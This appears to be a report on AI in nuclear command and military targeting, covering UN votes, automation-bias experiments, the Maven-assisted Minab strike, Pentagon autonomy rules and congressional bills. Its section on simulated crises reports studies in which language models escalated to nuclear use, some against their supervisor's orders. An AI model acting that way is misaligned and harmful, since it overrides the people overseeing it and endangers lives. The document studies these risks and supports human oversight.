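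Russia gave different reasons in the debate on 30 October, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states should discuss AI in nuclear forces as part of overall strategic stability, and mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, which he said would make any commitment speculative and open to varied interpretations. The table above supports his point about definitions. But about seven months later Russia itself made a commitment to human judgment without defining the term, so a lack of definitions evidently does not prevent it from making such commitments.

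Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China, India and Pakistan among the states that explained their votes, but not Israel or North Korea. Among the states that abstained on the resolution, Pakistan voted for the preamble's warning about malfunctions, intrusion and misleading AI outputs when that paragraph was put to a separate vote, while China and India abstained on it. India's later statement in Geneva was close to the resolution it had declined to support. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds in both the view that human judgment must remain central to nuclear decisions.

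The committee's separate vote on the fourth paragraph shows more about the governments' objections than their explanations do. That paragraph only puts the subject on the following year's agenda. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it, and China abstained. These governments did not want the General Assembly to keep discussing how they run their nuclear command systems, and better wording about AI's benefits would not have answered that objection.

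Some supporters were disappointed as well. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about further work, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which still refused to support it.

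Still, in the months around the vote, three governments did some of what the resolution's second paragraph asks for. China published its white paper between the committee's vote and the Assembly's, and India and Russia made their statements within six months of adoption. There is no evidence that the resolution prompted them, and the Russian statement appeared in a report for a conference that was due anyway. None of the three explained how it would put the principle into practice.

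### The diplomacy of 2026

The 2026 NPT review conference could have turned the separate reports into a shared commitment, but it was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says the five recognised nuclear powers methodically removed every passage that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February.

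The United Nations held its first meeting on military AI in general in Geneva from 15 to 17 June (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). A different resolution had authorised the meeting, by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed that resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024, and its delegation warned against a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to NDTV, India's ambassador told the meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". Kimball judged the exchanges inconclusive.

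Russia wants the nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves, but the major ones were still not holding such talks in July. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use their summit, planned for September in Washington, to open talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear systems. He complained that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

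### Proposals to go further

On 16 July 2026 an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, officials and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. They called for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also asked for meaningful human control, longer decision times, better crisis communications and "fail-safe reviews", in which each state examines whether AI could make its nuclear forces vulnerable to manipulation or unauthorised control.

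The effect of such a treaty would depend on how it defined "reckless". No government regards its own programme as reckless, so unless the treaty listed forbidden uses, every nuclear power could join without changing what it does.

Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement but otherwise through coordinated action. The sentence that Biden and Xi both accepted would be the easiest text to agree on. A treaty based on it would turn an existing promise into a legal duty but would not cover warning or planning. A treaty that also covered "informing" would do more to address false alarms, but negotiators would first have to agree on which actions count as critical.

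He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", barriers built into command systems so that AI cannot lead to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. One example is keeping AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. The software could display an alarm but could not send an order, so a person would have to read the alarm and act on it. This would prevent faulty software from launching weapons directly, but an officer or a president could still believe a false alarm and act on it.

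To guard against that danger, limits on AI have to apply at steps further from the launch. Kimball would ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive targeting", which means changing targets during a war. These bans would conflict with uses the military finds valuable. Vaddi would like AI to identify targets that other weapons have already destroyed or that no longer matter to the president's aims, and he thinks this might one day let the United States manage with fewer warheads. Governments are more likely to accept a barrier between warning and launch, because they would give up little that they want.

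The same European Leadership Network commentary proposes measures that states could take before agreeing on a treaty. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce large exercises. In a version for AI, states could begin by voluntarily sharing their principles for human control, giving notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and agreeing on a procedure for communicating about AI incidents. They could test existing hotlines and open new ones. They could also take weapons off high alert, which would make a launch slower and give leaders less reason to act on a warning alone.

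Suppose an autonomous drone on an exercise strays towards a missile base. If its owner has announced the exercise and has a working communication line to the other side, an officer on the other side can ask what is happening and get an answer within minutes, without either side revealing anything about its nuclear command system. But the line only helps if the other side believes the answer, so the commentary recommends regular contact between military officers before a crisis.

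Proposals that require disclosure will face more resistance. Kimball wants independent audits, and he wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations to a standing group of government experts. Vaddi says that each country keeps secret how it is bringing AI into its armed forces. The nuclear powers' votes in New York suggest that most would refuse to report to a body that states without nuclear weapons could influence. The European Leadership Network suggests starting instead in the existing forum of the five recognised nuclear powers, with a common agenda that includes human control and warning assessments made by AI. That would suit Russia's demand to keep the discussion among nuclear states, but it would leave out India and Pakistan, which have the least time to decide.

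### AI in early warning

McGuire objects that people misstate the pledges as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to spread throughout NC3 and greatly improve early warning and detection. Vaddi explains that this could make nuclear war less likely, because software that recognises an attack sooner, or combines intelligence a few minutes faster than people can, would give the president better information and more time to decide. The president might then choose to wait out an attack instead of firing at once. Software that compared every sensor could also have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip filled American displays with missiles that no sensor had detected.

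The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret large volumes of data. The command also has other missions, so this testimony does not prove that the warning system itself uses AI.

None of the pledges completely bans AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Even the American pledge, which covers informing the president, allows software to detect a launch as long as people remain involved in the critical steps between detection and the president's decision. A complete ban would give up real benefits, and the nuclear powers would almost certainly reject it.

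Kimball worries that AI may distort both the information people use and the choices they consider. A president might learn from one program that missiles are coming, from another what the enemy intends, and from a third which responses are available. If all three rely on the same faulty satellite data, their results will agree. An adviser may be unable to find out which sensor detected the launch, because the software has merged the signals. The president would then have no independent way to check whether the programs are right. If the third program lists only strikes, the president may never consider other responses, such as a phone call.

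McGuire's case for AI in early warning and Kimball's worry about it are compatible. The European Leadership Network's commentary allows for both by requiring, at a minimum, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Vaddi also wants people to make the final judgment, because he regards nuclear use as a political decision that depends on factors such as an enemy population's willingness to keep fighting.

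Time may be the hardest of these conditions to secure. Vaddi expects faster warning to give a president extra minutes, while Kimball expects AI to speed up war and leave less time for judgment. Both could be right, since the same software might detect an attack three minutes faster and let the enemy attack five minutes sooner. A state can also use the minutes it saves to prepare a faster launch, and none of the pledges would prevent that.

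## Whether the human in the loop really decides

A human-in-the-loop rule prevents few wrongful attacks if operators approve nearly everything a machine recommends, including its mistakes. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. Having the leader in the loop satisfies the rule, but the leader has no information about the attack except what the AI system supplied, and so has no good way to judge whether the recommendation is right.

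### Experiments on machine advice

Psychologists study automation bias by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and enough other information to notice the errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an aid caught 97 percent of the events that needed a response. Students with an aid caught only 59 percent of the events that the aid missed. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they knew that the gauges were reliable.

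*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which 558 people briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, people reversed themselves in well over half of cases. About 70 percent of their first answers were correct, compared with about 50 percent of their final ones.

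But people don't always defer to machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short course on AI could make some operators trust it more.

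These participants were students and members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more sceptical, but training can also teach people to trust a system, as it did with the Patriot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's operators sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

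A person approved that attack, but the British board of inquiry found that the crew had little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked wider information about friendly aircraft in the area. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the crew readied the launchers, although they had not meant to approve an attack.

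In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen.

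### How much a second look is worth

False alarms of nuclear attack pose the same problem in a more extreme form, because real attacks are much rarer than sensor faults. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. The sensors catch 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm once in 10,000 days.

Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks. The sensors would catch 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. About 1 percent of the alarms (99 out of 10,099) would therefore be real, even though the sensors are very good by ordinary standards.

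A second, independent sensor of the same quality would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks. Only about 1 of the first sensor's 10,000 false alarms would fall on the same day as a false alarm from the second. When both sensors report an attack, it is therefore real about 99 percent of the time. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 1 in 10,000.

| Evidence of an attack | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
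|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| A person sees only that sensor's data and accepts every alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but 1 in 100 false alarms comes from a fault that affects both | 98 | 101 | 49% |

A small shared fault removes much of the benefit of a second sensor. If 1 percent of false alarms come from something that misleads both sensors, such as a common computer or a training tape, an alarm from both is false about half the time. Better sensors would not help much, because the shared fault would cause nearly all the remaining false alarms.

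An officer who sees only the first sensor's data can still use knowledge of the world, as Petrov did in 1983. Suppose the officer reasons about politics and correctly dismisses 90 percent of false alarms, but wrongly dismisses 10 percent of real ones. Out of about 99 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, the officer would believe about 89 real ones and 1,000 false ones. About 8 percent of the alarms the officer believed would then be real, which is much higher than the 1 percent among all alarms but still far below 99 percent.

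The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the chance of an attack in a severe crisis is 1 in 1,000 per day, the same single alarm is real about 91 percent of the time. But a leader who wrongly believes that the enemy is about to strike, using the same calculation, will give a false alarm far too much weight. The starting estimate is a political judgment that sensors can't supply. The Soviet officials who feared an American first strike in the early 1980s made that judgment badly.

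### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (The Independent, 2026) reports that Maven recommended targets and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people made the final decision.

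Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were selected in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as the military could process before Maven. It also quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in a sworn statement that a workflow including the chatbot Grok had helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month. Another count gives more than 10,000 for American forces alone in the first four weeks.

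We cannot work out from these figures how long anyone spent reviewing a target. One person reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but 100 reviewers working 12-hour shifts would each have ten targets and 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the files long before the war.

Accounts suggest that review time was short. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small". *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Maven cut the time for drawing up lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. That doesn't show how long people took to approve the targets.

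Congress knows little more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that when Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, was asked whether a person always approves strikes, he replied, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it." Anthropic's software was also reportedly in use, but Amnesty International USA noted in June that the company's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets.

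On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, because AI does more of the work of identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists Feldstein, staff from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and two other researchers. None represented the Pentagon, which could have supplied the missing figures on review time.

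### The strike on the school in Minab

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from 156 to 182, the figure given by Iranian state media. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

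Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the US military's preliminary inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but a further examination followed because the failures went back years. By late November the Pentagon had not published anything.

The fullest public account of AI's role comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose numbers the administration had cut, did not assess the site. Commanders also bypassed warnings that the intelligence was outdated,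 according to reporting cited by Just Security.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?* (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI picked the school and whether a human verified the target. The public still has no official answer.

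These accounts can be reconciled. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people failed to update a record, software passed the mistake on, and other people approved it. A reviewer who opened the same record would have found the same label, much like the officer who looks at the first sensor again. Recent satellite images or a report from someone who knew the town would have been a second source. The warnings suggest that some of this information had reached the military. If so, the larger failure was that nobody was required to stop and resolve the conflict with the record before the strike.

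The case is therefore weak evidence that AI chose the wrong target by itself, but stronger evidence that a person giving final approval can miss an error in the data. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because we don't know how many bad recommendations reviewers rejected among the thousands of other targets.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have tested what AI systems would do if they made the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as leaders of countries in a simulated world, with options from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto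 and Benz, 2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) built a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it had happened.

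In 20 of the 21 games the models played, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Newspapers reported that the models went nuclear 95 percent of the time, but that figure is the share of games with at least one strike, not the share of decisions to strike. Full-scale attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. But no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

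GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 percent of its games with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. An AI adviser tested only without deadlines might therefore give quite different advice in the last ten minutes of a crisis.

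The games had no political consequences, no public and no deaths, and newer models have replaced all three that Payne used. More importantly for human-in-the-loop rules, neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues tested people advised by models. A president might reject an aggressive recommendation at once, or might accept it because it came with a confident forecast of the enemy's next move. To find out, researchers would have to put experienced officials through the same crisis with no adviser, a human adviser or an AI adviser, and compare what they chose.

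### People make mistakes without AI

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, because political leaders trust their own judgment too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. It argues that the greater danger is people who misjudge an opponent or have too little time. The argument about delegation is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether leaders would notice an error in what AI tells them.

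People have often made errors in lethal decisions. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them; they would have done better to trust the computer. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current practice can speed up such errors.

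AI could also help people question the assumptions behind a target list. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software might have flagged the school if it had compared every target with recent images, but it would have approved the school again if it had checked the list against the same old records.

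In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, while human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. Later versions may be much better, but even a person who is less accurate than the machine can improve the result if the two make different mistakes and a disagreement leads to another check rather than one side simply overruling the other.

In nuclear warning, AI might also give leaders the extra minutes that Vaddi hopes for, and they may need them. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and AI Frontiers predicts that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons will cut this to under 10 minutes.

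### What a useful rule would require

The evidence supports requiring not only a person's approval but also enough time for that person to consult a source other than the original recommendation. For a missile warning, that means at least enough time to get an answer from a separate sensor site, which American officers did within minutes in 1979. The Patriot crew's one minute might have been enough if they had had a working link to the wider air picture, but even ten minutes might not have helped without one.

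The information also has to come from independent sources. Two screens, two programs or two officers count as one source if they all depend on the same database. A rule could require that the person deciding see at least one piece of evidence that did not pass through the system making the recommendation, and be told where each piece came from. To prevent the Minab strike, the rule would also have had to require someone to resolve any conflict between the sources before an attack.

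Finally, the person must be able to refuse. If the person doesn't respond or the connection is lost, the weapon should not fire, and an officer who refuses should not have to prove that the machine is wrong. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions.

Neither of the two rival standards, meaningful human control and appropriate levels of human judgment, sets a minimum review time or a test of the reviewer's independence. A military could still measure whether its reviewers make a difference by planting known errors in the recommendations during exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they approve 95 of 100 planted errors, their approval provides almost no safeguard.

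## The United States directive on autonomous weapons and the attempt to make it law

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the revision as the directive's first major update. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original.

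The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not use the phrase "human in the loop." The Pentagon may build and use weapons that choose their own targets, usually after a special review. Many people believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, and news reports can give that impression. Small Wars Journal, for example, describes it as requiring human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons, which a reader could easily take to mean approval of every strike.

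### How the directive sorts weapons

If an operator picks out a particular column of enemy tanks and sends a drone to attack it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person has selected a "specific target group." If the operator instead tells the same drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because the directive does not accept a type of target as a specific group.

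The category therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose.

| Weapon and use | Category | Special review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a flight of aircraft that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
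| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with the crew watching, against a sudden missile attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed ship |
| Similar gun defending an uncrewed vessel, with a remote operator watching | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Sentry gun that chooses and shoots people approaching a base, with an operator watching | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because the exemptions cover only attacks on objects |
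| Device that finds vehicles and stops their engines without destroying them | Autonomous | No, if the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone, later reprogrammed to attack lorries | Autonomous | Yes, again, if the new targets differ substantially |

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most for the war with Iran. Software such as Maven recommends targets to planners but does not fire weapons, so it appears to fall outside the directive unless the Pentagon makes it part of a weapon system.

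### Review, testing and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get an operator's input before continuing. They also check the risk to people and objects that are not targets, protection against tampering, test plans and a preliminary legal review.

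A second review takes place before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research chief. By then the developers must have demonstrated what they promised. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that trained operators can understand its status and switch it off.

The testing rules also cover weapons that are exempt from the review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for behaviour nobody anticipated, and check after software changes that safety features still work. They should also reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", for which the directive gives no figure. Under the directive, this does not mean minimising the risk by never attacking.

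The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the testing and legal reviews that the directive also requires, but the senior review is the only step at which officials outside the service that wants the weapon must all agree to it.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, and turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. The revision did not add major new limits. It is uncertain whether officials had followed the old process. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The Pentagon might have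 had no weapon that needed a review, classified every weapon as exempt, or held reviews in secret.

Congress has since required the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of waivers. These laws still leave the Pentagon free to rewrite the directive.

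### What the Senate committee's text would add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomy to its draft of the annual defence authorization act. Most of the wording came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Other parts came from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

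The main provision is section 1647, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces. A separate section, 1653, deals with human oversight of the use of force. Section 1647 would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. It also contains these safeguards:

- **Supervision:** operators can supervise the weapon during its mission.
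- **Termination:** commanders or operators can intervene or stop the use of force at every stage.
- **Manual fail-safes:** a person can take manual control if an enemy jams, deceives or damages the autonomous system.
- **Targeting records:** the system stores its target data, its decision logic and what the operators did, so that investigators can review an attack.
- **Incident repository:** the Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting.

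The records and the repository would be new, and they would address problems that the strike on the school in Minab exposed. Section 1647 covers AI that helps validate targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves. If the records included times, investigators could learn how long a reviewer had spent on a target. The repository would also include cases in which software chose a wrong target that nobody attacked. The Pentagon could then begin to compare the errors that people caught with those they missed.

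The first three safeguards are weaker than they look because each applies only "when appropriate given system design", and all of them only "to the maximum extent practicable". Some flexibility has a technical reason. Jamming may cut the radio link an operator needs to take control of a distant drone, so a manual fail-safe may be impossible just when it is needed. The drone could be programmed to stop attacking if it lost the link, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. Section 1647 does not settle which of these outcomes the military should accept.

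The text also does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate. It defines two "levels of human judgment", but bases them on the harm a weapon could do if it failed. A weapon at the higher level must pass the full set of tests, but the text does not specify what the operator must know or approve.

Some of the text's changes would loosen the existing review, although the Arms Control Association describes the text as codifying it. The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon, whereas the text would have one under secretary, or someone else the defence secretary chose, verify it after consulting the vice chairman. Supervised weapons that defend objects other than crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks would become exempt. Exempt weapons would also not have to meet the text's main design and testing requirements, whereas the directive excuses such weapons only from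 the senior review. Other changes would tighten the review, since each verification would expire after three years and section 1647 has no equivalent of the deputy secretary's waiver.

Section 1647 would also change the definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon would not count as autonomous merely because it used "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a class of target that an operator had designated before launch. A drone sent after any tank of a certain model is autonomous under the directive, but under section 1647 its maker could argue that it isn't if it searches for tanks only in the last part of its flight. Definitions were already in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon's definitions need an update.

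Independent testing would depend on funding as well as law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request included a two-thirds cut to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that would oversee the testing.

### The ban on AI launch decisions

Section 1647 is much firmer about nuclear weapons. The defence secretary could not use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provided otherwise. Congress had considered the subject before, and the proposals differ mainly in whether they cover targeting.

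| Text | Status | What it does | Does it restrict AI in nuclear targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Not enacted as a separate bill | Denies federal money for nuclear launches by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Yes, if the weapon lacks meaningful human control |
| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act | Law | States a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No specific limit |
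| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Introduced | Bans AI from targeting nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Section 1647 of the Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | Approved by the committee | Bans AI from deciding to launch or detonate | No |

Section 1647 would turn the policy in the 2025 act into a prohibition, but only for the decision to launch. An AI system could still choose the targets in a war plan and recommend an attack. Gillibrand's bill would cover those earlier steps, where a mistake could shape the options a president sees. It would also forbid uses that some officials consider valuable, which may explain why the committee accepted the narrower ban. The committee's wording is also narrower than that of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which covers actions critical to informing the president.

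### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. It reached the Senate calendar on 15 June, but on 14 July a vote to end debate on whether to take it up failed by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Ending debate requires 60 votes. BillTrack50 (2026) records that senators withdrew the motion to take up the bill on 23 July, and LegiScan lists another motion to proceed four days later.

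The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version by 44 to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reports. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the House draft for updating policies on autonomous weapons without strengthening human control. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so negotiators could drop or weaken section 1647 even if the defence bill passes.

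The Senate bill had apparently not become law by the end of November. It would provide for a new command for autonomous warfare, and a Pentagon memo of 30 November still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for one.

### The push for more autonomy

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Small Wars Journal reports that Kelly's amendment to the defence bill would effectively override the memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because the amendment, by the same account, codifies the directive, which already permits weapons that attack without further human approval. A statute would, however, stop a president from weakening the directive's rules by memorandum.

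On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and help industry build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the memo says that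 without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command would not by itself take people out of the loop, since a pilot can fly an unmanned aircraft and choose every target. But with many drones, approving each target individually requires many operators. If 1,000 drones each found a target in the same ten minutes and an operator needed two minutes to check one, the military would need 200 operators working without a break. It could hire them, attack fewer targets, shorten the checks or let the drones decide. The directive permits letting the drones decide, after review, and a commander who wants to use them quickly will have reason to prefer that option.

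### Anthropic's limit on the Pentagon

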